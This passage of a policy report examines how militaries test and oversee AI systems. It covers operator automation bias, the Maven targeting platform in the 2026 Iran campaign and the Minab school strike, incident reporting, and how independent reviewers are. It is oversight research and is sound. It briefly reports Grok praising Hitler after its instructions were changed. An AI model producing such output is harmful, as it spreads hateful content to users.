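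The published results also omit how many of the faulty plans the operators caught, which is the most important figure for assessing human review. Henley reports that operators' trust increased during DASH-3. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Treating the outputs as drafts is sensible, but trust can increase whether or not operators are finding the errors.

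More accurate tools may make errors harder to catch. An officer using a tool that is right 97% of the time would see about one bad plan in 33. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. Total errors may still fall because the tool makes so few, but a commander can't assume that the human check works as well as it did with a less accurate one.

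### Confidence displays and training

The experiments give modest support to one remedy, which is showing users how far to trust a system. In the nine-country survey, describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by about 1.7 percentage points. Cadets responded more strongly, switching in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was labelled as extensively tested and 4.6% when it wasn't. The label made almost no difference among the young people they were compared with.

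Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets' trust is well calibrated. But the researchers had randomly decided whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets were responding to a label, which helps only if the label is true and otherwise does harm. Neither experiment tried showing a percentage beside each answer, like the 90% shown by the Air Force's program in 2021. In the Air Force's case, such a display would have made matters worse. A more useful display might show how accurate the system was when tested in conditions like the current ones, and warn the user if it hasn't been tested in them.

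Adding an explanation of the machine's output may not help either. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that simplistic or confusing explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that the best designs make users check the output independently.

Training operators on known failures makes sense, but there is little measurement of whether it works. After 2003 the Army added incidents like those in Iraq to Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley says the Army's most important change was perhaps accepting that Patriot can be wrong, but that training hardly got longer. He gives no figures on whether crews now catch more errors.

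A short introduction to AI could backfire. If the curve Horowitz and Kahn found reflects cause and effect, a course that gives complete beginners a little familiarity with AI would make them more willing to follow the machine, without teaching them when not to. CSET recommends qualification standards for users, with requalification where appropriate. Requalification could become a heavy burden with monthly software updates.

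Units could measure the effect of training by planting known errors in the machine's outputs during exercises. If a staff catches 12 of 20 planted errors before a course and 17 of 20 different but equally difficult ones afterwards, the course probably helped, though a sample that small could mislead. The exercise should also include correct outputs, because a staff that has learned to reject everything will catch every error too.

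### Time to review

More time helps only if the reviewer learns something in that time. The Tornado's crew would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited, because the display was about to change. The second review that commanders later introduced failed because an officer misunderstood, or forgot, what the order would make the machine do. In the nine-country experiment, people switched more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds could combine shorter deadlines with hidden features, so they don't isolate the effect of time.

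Checking plans may take up much of the time that planning tools save. If an officer needs two minutes to check one plan, checking ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staffs in DASH-2 took to write three from scratch. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% of them were valid, about 90 of each 300 would be invalid, and no staff could find them all by reading. Software could rule out simple mistakes, such as using infrared weapons in cloud, and leave people to study a few of the best plans.

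Staff under pressure may skip the check, and militaries often buy these tools for their speed. In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to give commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. Rules can easily set a minimum review time, but it should be based on how long a competent person needs to find the likely errors, which a unit can measure in exercises.

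### Practice without the tool and the WARP Act

An officer who no longer writes plans may gradually lose the knowledge needed to recognise a bad one. Airlines have faced a similar problem. In 2009, ice disrupted the speed readings on an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and it crashed. CSET describes concern afterwards that automation had eroded pilots' skills, though many confusing alerts also contributed to the crash. Regular practice without the tool might preserve officers' skills, but there is little evidence on how much practice users of military AI need or how quickly their skills decline without it.

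A bill by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton would require the Pentagon to find out. The U.S. Senate's *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* (2026), or WARP Act, sets out the measurements the researchers would have to make:

1. how well people do a task before they start using AI
2. how their performance changes while they use it routinely
3. how well they do when the AI is removed or unavailable
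4. how long they take to return to their original standard
5. what helps them keep their skills

The research could also cover operators' confidence and the accuracy of their decisions under simulated attack. Comparing the two would show whether that confidence was justified. The defence secretary would have to begin the assessment by 1 August 2027, report to Congress within a year of the bill becoming law and deliver the results of long-term studies within three years. If the bill became law in January 2027 and the Pentagon started on the last permitted day, researchers would have about five months before the first report was due.

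The bill requires recommendations on training and doctrine but doesn't set a minimum amount of practice without AI. It may also come too late for some baseline measurements. GenAI.mil is already in wide use, so researchers who want to know how well staff officers wrote before they had a chatbot will have to find people who still don't use one, and those people may differ from their colleagues in other ways. The Pentagon can still take baseline measurements for battle-planning tools that have yet to enter service.

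## Whether combat use supplies the missing evidence

An AI system gets far more trials in war than it can on a test range. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of their 2026 campaign against Iran. The enemy and the pressure on crews are also real. Supporters of fast fielding expect this experience to make up for the tests they cut short. But engineers can learn about reliability from a strike only if someone later finds out whether the software was right.

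### What a military would have to record

To measure how reliable a targeting system is in war, a military needs four kinds of record:

- ground truth, meaning evidence from outside the system about what was really at each location
- the software's outputs as they appeared at the time, with the version number
- the proposals that people rejected, and whether they were right to reject them
- the results of similar work done without the system

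Suppose an area contains 1,200 genuine targets. The software proposes 1,000 locations, of which 800 are genuine targets. Reviewers reject 150 proposals, 120 of them correctly. The military strikes the remaining 850 locations, of which 770 are genuine targets.

| What the military checks | Result |
|---|---|
| Only the locations it struck | 770 of 850 were genuine (91%) |
| Every location the software proposed | 800 of 1,000 were genuine (80%) |
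| Every genuine target in the area | The software found 800 of 1,200 (67%) |

A commander who saw only the first line would credit the software with the reviewers' work and would not know that it had missed 400 targets.

Suppose analysts without the software would have found 700 of the targets and proposed 100 wrong locations. The software then finds more of the targets than they do (67% against 58%), but a larger share of its proposals are wrong (20% against 12.5%). Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong strike does.

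Ground truth is the hardest of the four to get. Troops who capture an area can inspect the wreckage, but an air campaign offers few such chances. After NATO bombed Yugoslav forces in Kosovo in 1999, investigators on the ground found far fewer wrecked tanks than NATO had reported hitting.

### What the Maven Smart System does

People use the name Maven for two things. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme, begun in 2017, whose algorithms look for objects in drone video and satellite images. The Maven Smart System is a software platform, built mainly by the data company Palantir, that shows those detections on a single map with other intelligence. US Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, was feeding its version from 179 sources of data in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

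The platform draws a yellow box around an object that its algorithms have detected, and a user can confirm or correct the label. The user can then pick the object as a target and compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. After ordering the strike, the user watches the effects through the same system. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* groups these steps into three functions: generating targets, matching weapons to them and assessing the damage.

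Accounts differ on how much of the work a language model did. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the platform, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that helps coordinate the other parts and makes them easier to use, but does not recommend targets directly.

The platform has so many parts that one accuracy figure can't describe it. Its image software might label a building correctly while the database entry for that building is ten years out of date. Testers would need separate error rates for the detections, the stored intelligence, the weapon rankings and the damage assessments.

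### What the strike numbers measure

The published figures for the campaign are mostly about speed. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House's count for the first 38 days, which averages about 340 targets a day and includes more than 2,000 command posts and related sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. The White House said all the targets were legitimate, but the New York Times and others reported the destruction of civilian buildings.

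According to the journalist Katrina Manson, cited by GZERO Media (2026), the Maven platform could handle about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. She also says that people's ability to cross-check the results is eroding.

Even the gain in speed is uncertain, because it depends on what the pace is compared with. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before the platform existed. Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Aircraft, weapons and the number of targets prepared in advance have all changed since 2003, so neither figure shows how much of the increase came from the software.

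CSIS also cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the platform to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in Iraq. This is the best public evidence that the platform saves labour. CSIS says the platform speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but it quantifies only gains in speed and staffing.

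The Pentagon does not appear to have published an error rate for Maven in the Iran campaign. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on the system's performance there. Outsiders can't easily find out, because the project has been exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests for years, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven. The Pentagon may well have internal figures, but if so, they are not available for public debate in Congress or to allied buyers of the system.

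### Where the 60% figure comes from

With no official figures available, many articles on the Iran campaign repeat the 60% accuracy figure for Maven. It comes from a Bloomberg article by Manson, published in February 2024, two years before the campaign. The article compared Maven's algorithms with human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Those who repeat the figure seldom give the sensor, the terrain or the number of images, and without these details nobody can tell how far it applies elsewhere.

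The 60% figure covers only image recognition, one part of the Maven platform. The test also compared people with algorithms, whereas people in the Iran campaign worked with them. No official source appears to have applied the figure to the 2026 campaign, and neither it nor the White House's strike count measures Maven's accuracy there.

The figures from Maven's first use in combat are no easier to interpret. The Pentagon sent the algorithms to Somalia at the end of 2017 to find people and vehicles in drone video. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relayed a report that the algorithms were about 80% accurate a week after combat trials began. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, writes that the early detections were wrong more than half the time. Both figures could be true. If a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software marks 80 of them along with 90 rocks and shadows, it has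 found 80% of the vehicles, but about 53% of its marks are wrong.

The operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Later, during a raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Anyone who heard only one of these accounts would misjudge the system.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The strike of 28 February killed at least 165 people according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), and at least 175 according to Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that in March a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault and suggested outdated targeting data as a possible cause.

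The school building had once been part of an Iranian naval base. Satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. The school had a website and was active on social media, Air Force Times noted. An American analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder. Others missed the analyst's note, and the military's systems did not share the information with each other.

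There is less agreement on how the school got onto a target list. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the site was added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. But the same article quotes officials who told the New York Times that the error was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology". *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) relies mostly on unnamed sources, who say the base was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades.

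Defense One argues that Maven let targets move through the process faster than people could validate them, but it infers this from the outcome. If Albergotti's sources are right, analysts had years to correct the entry, and the pace of the war affected only the last review, in the day or two before the strike. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* also blames faulty historical data, though it says AI tools almost certainly helped with some step, such as choosing the weapon.

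AI might even have prevented the strike. Albergotti reports that reviewers who noticed something odd about a site could request a software comparison of its old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. If nobody did, part of the failure was that the military didn't use an available tool that might have helped.

An official report could settle much of this if it established whether Maven proposed the site or merely displayed it, when someone had last updated the entry, and how long the reviewers spent on it. By July the military had interviewed service members involved in the strike but had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings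 from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that the official report was nearly finished but would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. It does not appear to have come out by early December.

Even a full account of Minab would not give an error rate. This mistake became known because it killed so many children, while a mistaken strike on an empty warehouse might never make the news. To estimate the rate, investigators could draw about 300 of the 13,000 strikes at random and check each against independent evidence. If all the targets were what the planners believed them to be, the Pentagon could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its strikes had gone to misidentified targets. That result would cover the people and the machines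 together, so investigators would also need Maven's original proposals to judge Maven alone.

### Why combat records can overstate accuracy

As with the launcher detector discussed earlier, targets the software misses do not appear in its records. The military may learn of a missed launcher when it fires, but someone then has to check the earlier images to see whether the launcher was visible. Without that check, a system that proposes only the easiest targets will appear highly accurate.

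Damage assessments may also repeat the original mistake. For example, the software might mistake a wooden decoy for a launcher. After the strike, the same kind of camera would show a burnt object of the right size in the right place, and the analyst would record a destroyed launcher. Maven helps with both targeting and damage assessment, so the risk is real, though the Pentagon may check the assessments against other sources. According to Klare, the system can also review damage reports and use them to produce new target lists within minutes. An error in the first assessment could then affect the next day's strikes.

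Users' corrections to Maven's labels could be valuable evidence because they show how often users reject the software's proposals, but their value depends on how carefully users check the labels. One officer in Manson's book describes approving the algorithm's conclusions in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." If engineers treat each acceptance as proof that the label was right, automation bias will inflate the measured accuracy. Retraining the model on those labels would then teach it to repeat its mistakes. A second analyst who labelled a sample of the images without seeing the software's answers would provide a better check.

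People also tend to credit a new tool with whatever succeeds while it is in use. Pigman writes that "it can be assumed" that Maven played a central role in the pace of the strikes. It probably contributed, but analysts had listed many of the targets before the war. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, predicted in a remark broadcast by Democracy Now! that people would look back on the campaign as a historic first, and Palantir has an obvious interest in that view.

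Claims about disasters that AI would have prevented have the same weakness. In 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul, carried out without Maven, killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team later wrote that the civilians would have lived if Google employees' opposition had not delayed the project. But nobody ran Maven on the Kabul video before the strike, so the claim is a guess. Engineers could test it by running the software on recordings from before past strikes, both good and bad, and checking which strikes it would have flagged as possible mistakes.

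Finally, combat data come from one war. Most of the target types the White House listed for Iran are large or fixed, such as factories and command posts. A high score against them would be poor evidence of how well a system performs against mobile launchers in a forest.

### What Ukraine's drones have yielded

Ukraine has a better source of ground truth. Its small attack drones film their targets until just before impact, and another drone often films the result. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system, had collected about two million hours of drone video since 2022. Developers can use such footage to train software that recognises vehicles or steers a drone through the last part of its flight when jamming cuts the pilot's radio link.

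Kateryna Bondar wrote in a 2025 study for CSIS that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. This is much closer to a comparison of performance with and without the system than any public figure for Maven. The difference is large enough that moderate errors in the figures would not erase it. But these are field estimates, and pilots may have used the drones with autonomous navigation against different targets or in different weather.

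If a pilot chooses the target and the software only follows it, a hit measures steering. It proves that the drone reached the vehicle, but not that the software could have told a Russian vehicle from a Ukrainian one. The missile that hit the school in Minab also seems to have gone where its planners sent it. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the strike as a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare and blamed the coordinates, not AI.

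Ukraine's records also have gaps. Units earn points for hits they can prove on video and exchange the points for equipment, so they have much more reason to upload successes than failures. A jammed drone may also stop sending video before anyone can see why it missed. Developers who trained and tested their software only on uploaded hits would know least about the conditions in which it fails.

Maven's work for Ukraine could have provided an independent check. From 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps used the system to pass possible targets to Ukrainian forces, who then decided what to strike. According to Kraus, the corps passed 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. A tally of how many locations the Ukrainians accepted, and what they found there, would measure the system's accuracy better than a count of targets passed, but no such tally seems to be public.

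### Repositories for failures and near misses

In 2026 both houses of Congress drafted rules that would make the Pentagon collect reports of AI failures. The more detailed version is in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft from May. It would require prompt reports to a single official whenever an AI system does one of the following:

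- causes unintended harm to operations, safety or security
- operates outside its approved limits
- seriously degrades performance in real or realistic conditions
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm

The last item covers near misses, such as a mistaken target that a reviewer catches in time. People would also have to report exploitable weaknesses. The official would sort each report by whether it needs a local, programme-level or department-wide response. For the most serious reports, the department would have to write a plan to correct the problem and check that any fixes were in place before continuing to use the system.

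The draft would protect service members, civilian staff and contractors from punishment for reporting in good faith. It would also give investigators a way to get the system's logs. Congress would receive an unclassified report every year from 2027 to 2031, possibly with a classified annex.

The Arms Control Association reported that the incident repository in the Senate committee's draft would likewise cover failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. When the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee announced the negotiated bill on 8 December, they did not say whether it included either repository.

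The House's definition might not cover the Minab strike. If Maven only displayed an outdated entry that people had written, an official might decide that no AI system had caused the harm and leave the strike out. The repository would then miss a type of failure that faster targeting could make more common. It would be safer to record every serious error in work that involved AI and to determine the cause afterwards. That requires knowing when AI was involved, and a US military spokesperson has admitted that for some strikes the military can't tell.

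Public databases list some incidents before there is evidence that AI contributed to them, so a researcher who counted these entries would be counting allegations. The AI Incident Database's *Palantir* page appropriately lists the Minab strike as "purportedly" AI-enabled. By contrast, the OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an entry labelled as AI-generated, states as fact that Maven's recommendations contributed to the attack.

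### How aviation collects its evidence

The House draft directs the Pentagon to borrow from established safety-reporting programmes, the best known of which are in aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

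The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, issue alerts about urgent hazards and put the reports in a public database. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

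Such reports can show how things go wrong but not how often, because people choose whether to report. A rise in reports may mean more danger or more trust in the reporting system, and NASA warns users not to treat the numbers as rates. The House draft has the same limitation, since it would require the Pentagon to tell Congress how many reports it received but not how many times its forces used the AI systems.

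Airlines fill this gap with data from routine flights. Recorders measure speed, height and hundreds of other values on every flight, and analysts look for flights that went outside safe limits, for example by starting a landing too fast. Since they know the total number of flights, they can calculate how often this happens and see whether new training makes it less frequent.

The Pentagon could calculate similar rates for Maven from a random sample of its logs, because one platform handles each target from detection to damage assessment. The logs would have to stay secret, since an enemy could use them to learn what the software fails to detect, but the Pentagon could still publish the error rate for each type of target.

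## How independent a reviewer has to be

Someone has to read the logs, test reports and red-team findings on a military AI system, and that person may have reasons to go easy on it. A programme manager may need the system to enter service on time, and a supplier may need a good score to win its next contract. A reviewer can also be independent in one respect but not in another, so it helps to ask five separate questions:

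1. Who pays the reviewer? An official who dislikes the findings may be able to cut the reviewer's budget.
2. Who chooses the tests? New M16 rifles passed because the Army let the manufacturer test them with a propellant that the troops did not have.
3. Who sees the raw data? A reviewer who sees only an average score of 95% can't find out that the software missed every launcher.
4. Who may publish? If only the programme office reads the findings, Congress and the next buyer can't act on them.
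5. Who can stop fielding? A reviewer without this power has to persuade someone who has it.

The table applies these questions to the main arrangements in the United States, Britain and NATO. It includes a team that section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to create.

| Reviewer | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | Who sees the raw data | Who may publish | Who can stop fielding |
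|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's operational test office | Congress, through the defence budget | The office approves plans for major programmes | The office, by law | The office, in reports to Congress | The office can delay mass production but not early fielding |
| Armed services' test agencies | Their own service | The agency, with the test office's approval on major programmes | The agency and the test office | The service | The service's leaders |
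| CDAO, which promotes adoption | The Pentagon | Mostly project teams, using CDAO guidance | Project teams, and the CDAO if they share it | The Pentagon | Mostly the organisation that runs the project |
| Section 1533 team | The Pentagon | The team sets standard procedures | Not stated in the law | The law requires only briefings to Congress | Not stated in the law |
| Britain's senior officers for AI | Their own organisation | Project teams, within the ministry's rules | Project teams, who supply evidence | The ministry | Officials or ministers, depending on the risk |
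| NATO's review board | Not stated | Project owners, who assess themselves | Project owners | NATO | NATO and its member states |
| The vendor | The vendor, or the buyer through the contract | The vendor, unless the contract sets them | The vendor | The vendor | The buyer |
| Outside assessors at AI companies | Varies | The assessor, within an agreed scope | The assessor, as far as the company allows | The assessor, after any redactions | The company for release, the military for use |

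### Testers, promoters and sellers

The operational test office is the most independent of these reviewers because Congress wrote its powers into law. Its weak point is its budget, which the Pentagon recently proposed cutting by two-thirds. Congress has also protected certain cyber red teams that support operational tests. Under section 1507 of the 2026 defence authorization act, the defence secretary can't abolish them without first sending Congress a certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

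The armed services' own agencies supply the crews and run the tests. These agencies are independent of the office that manages a programme, but they answer to the service chiefs who want the equipment. They can readily report that a screen is hard to read in sunlight, because the service will want to fix it, but they will find it harder to report that a programme the service favours doesn't work.

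The CDAO has a sharper conflict, because it has to speed up the use of AI and also help to check it. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, CDAO officials describe the job of their Responsible AI Division as "accelerating AI adoption" by building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, while streamlining regulatory barriers. These aims conflict only when a system tests badly, because the division can't both speed up its adoption and hold it back.

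The Pentagon increased the pressure to move quickly in August 2025, when it placed the CDAO under its research chief. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) quotes the memo as saying the purpose was to "drive AI adoption". Andrew Mapes, a CDAO official, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had "freed us up to move much more quickly" on the AI strategy. Hegseth also told the research chief to set up the board that can waive the department's testing rules.

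The CDAO influences tests mainly through guidance. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) points out that the core testing rules for military software programmes don't contain everything AI testers need, and that CDAO documents fill the gap. The department also offers an AI assurance toolkit, which Tradewinds, a Pentagon marketplace for AI, describes as a "self-evaluation resource" for project teams.

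Projects may not follow guidance of this kind. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four answered that no requirement for their project matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor their project's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, so ten selected cases can't show how common these gaps are.

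A vendor knows its own training data and can run thousands of tests overnight, but it decides which failures to show the customer. Khlaaf, quoted by the AI Now Institute, says independent assessment of companies' claims has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. A buyer can get some of the benefits of both vendor testing and independent assessment by writing the tests into the contract, asking for every individual result, and keeping a set of test images the vendor never sees.

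### The assessment team required by section 1533

Congress wanted the Pentagon to have one standard way of judging its AI models. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), part of the annual defence act, puts the head of the CDAO in charge of a team to write it. The other members represent:

- the Pentagon's research chief and its chief information officer
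- the AI and information chiefs of the armed services, the combatant commands and the Joint Staff
- the officials who run buying for each service

The defence secretary may add others to the team. The law doesn't name the operational test office, so the team could do all its work without the department's most independent testers.

The team has to write a framework for assessing models already in use and guidelines for judging new ones. The framework must set standards of performance, procedures for testing, rules on documents and security, and periods for validating a model. The team also decides how thorough an assessment each use needs, given its risk, and designs a process for approving uses. The framework must also include procedures for using other government agencies' assessments, which would save work when the department and another agency use a model for the same job.

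| Deadline | What the Pentagon must do |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose organisations to lead on different uses of AI |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Close the team, after choosing a successor |

As of early December 2026, there is no clear public sign that the team exists. The law requires the secretary to brief the defence committees within 30 days of each step but not to tell the public, so the team may have been working for months.

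Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that Congress set no minimum level of performance and left important terms undefined. They also doubt that the schedule suits a technology whose developers release new models many times a year. Under Hegseth's strategy, forces should receive a new model within 30 days of its release, so the department could replace its models many times before the framework is ready.

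The definition of a "major" system may cause more trouble than the dates. To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users a year, among other conditions, and Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful tools may have far fewer. Targeting is one example. In the Army exercises with Maven, about 20 people matched a targeting cell that had once needed more than 2,000. Maven as a whole has many users, but a separate tool built for one such cell would fall below the threshold because it saved so much labour.

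Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, thinks the framework may emphasize safety less than the law's wording suggests, because the Pentagon tolerates more risk. The team's membership makes that more likely. But even a framework written by enthusiasts would be useful if it made project teams report results in the same form, since outsiders could then compare them.

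Section 1061 of the act gives Congress information without creating a reviewer. It requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of waiving the senior review of an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. The notice must be unclassified, identify the weapon, explain the reasons for the waiver and state how long it is expected to last. The committees can't cancel the waiver, but they can question the officials who granted it early enough to make a difference.

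### Britain's rules for dependable AI

Britain relies more on named officials than on a separate test office. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, tells project teams to rate each use of AI by how likely harm is and how bad it would be. The rating determines who must approve the project.

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
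| Critical or severe | The ministry's second most senior civil servant, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | Committees that oversee the whole ministry, such as the one that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project |

Teams rate a project by its residual risk, the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. This could let some projects escape outside scrutiny. Suppose a team rates a targeting aid as a major risk but lowers the rating to moderate because an operator approves every target. The team's own organisation can then approve the project. If operators accept almost everything the software proposes, the safeguard is weak and the project should have gone to a higher level for approval. The rules single out weapons and novel or contentious uses for special attention, which may catch such cases.

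The UK Ministry of Defence checks compliance through its own hierarchy. Each large defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board sends the ministry's second most senior civil servant a yearly statement backed by evidence that auditors could examine. By October 2025, 17 organisations had such an officer, including the Army and the Hydrographic Office. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) explains that these officers oversee procedures and training but do not develop, test or certify AI systems.

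JSP 936 requires some independence in testing. Project teams must keep verification data apart from the data they use for training and tuning, and a separate team uses it to check the model. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable limits, the organisation must withdraw it until officials at the right level have reviewed it. Large or ethically risky projects "should" have an independent ethics check, but the ministry uses "should" for good practice that isn't compulsory.

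Since 2021 the UK Ministry of Defence has also run an ethics panel with outside members from universities, industry and civil society, including critics. The panel had met ten times by October 2025. At one meeting the ministry asked for advice on how the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency were putting JSP 936 into practice, but chose not to seek comments on the document's text at that point, according to the ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). The panel can point out a weak procedure, but its role is advisory.

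The ministry admits that much of this is unfinished. When it published JSP 936, it described the rules as an "aiming point or ideal end state", and in October 2025 it called their implementation "formative". The ministry was judging its own work, and it assessed how well its organisations had set up their procedures, so an organisation could do well and still use a detector that works badly in haze.

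### NATO's Data and AI Review Board

NATO's board has one expert from each member state, drawn from government, universities, companies or civil society. In the board's founding document, NATO tells it to turn six principles, including lawfulness and reliability, into practical tools. People who run NATO's own AI projects assess themselves against the principles from time to time. Member states can choose whether to use the tools. The board must avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

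The board's main product was meant to be a certification standard. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) said the alliance expected to finish it by the end of that year. Britain's ministry wrote in November 2024 that the board was still developing it, and there is no clear public sign that NATO has issued it since. NATO also developed a toolkit with the Pentagon, but an American official told Breaking Defense that this version isn't public.

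NATO plans a process standard, which covers how a team builds and manages a system. Even with the finished standard, an assessor could confirm that a team had recorded where its data came from and named someone responsible for errors, and still not know the system's error rate.

NATO's version of the Maven Smart System went into use by another route. NATO units tried it in exercises over the previous year, and in June 2026 an official of the agency that had helped deliver it wrote to the alliance's military headquarters that the system met all the command's requirements. A separate NATO board approved its security for use on classified networks. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) describes these steps but doesn't mention the AI review board or give an accuracy figure. The review board may have advised in private,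 but the public account shows a more independent check of the system's security than of its accuracy.

### What a military inherits from AI companies

A military that buys a commercial model also benefits from the tests its maker has already run. Some makers now give outside evaluators access too. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

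Under this arrangement, METR has already disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In November it wrote that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI progress was speeding up, which suggests that access had not made METR reluctant to criticize Anthropic. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers cannot check METR's conclusion against that evidence.

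A defence ministry can use such work to decide which suppliers deserve a closer look. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), on third-party assessment of AI companies, cites the distinction accountants make between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance, which buyers would do well to borrow. With limited assurance, an accountant does a fairly light check and reports only that nothing seemed wrong. Reasonable assurance takes more work and supports a positive opinion that the statement is right.

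But neither level would show how well a model does an army's own work. METR's November report was about the pace of AI research, so it can't be used to estimate how often a model misreads an intercepted message. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies seem to recognise this gap. In March 2026 they invited companies to propose a system that the government could use to run its own tests of models, according to DefenseScoop (2026). They wanted it to simulate failing networks, attack models automatically, and compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together.

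An outside assessment can also go out of date even when the model stays the same. In 2025 the chatbot Grok praised Hitler after its maker, xAI, changed the instructions it receives before each conversation. A military that relied on an earlier assessment would have needed to know about that change and test again.

Under JSP 936, Britain's Ministry of Defence must have as much confidence in AI it buys as in AI it builds, and suppliers must justify their use of other companies' software. If a supplier can't provide enough evidence, the ministry's own team may have to produce it. This rule is sensible, but the ministry needs people who can run the tests.

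### The case for keeping reviewers close

Independence has drawbacks. An engineer on the project would know that someone replaced a camera last week and could look at the test results the same afternoon. An outsider may need months to get a security clearance and understand the system. By then the design is expensive to change, and the project manager may see the reviewer as an opponent.

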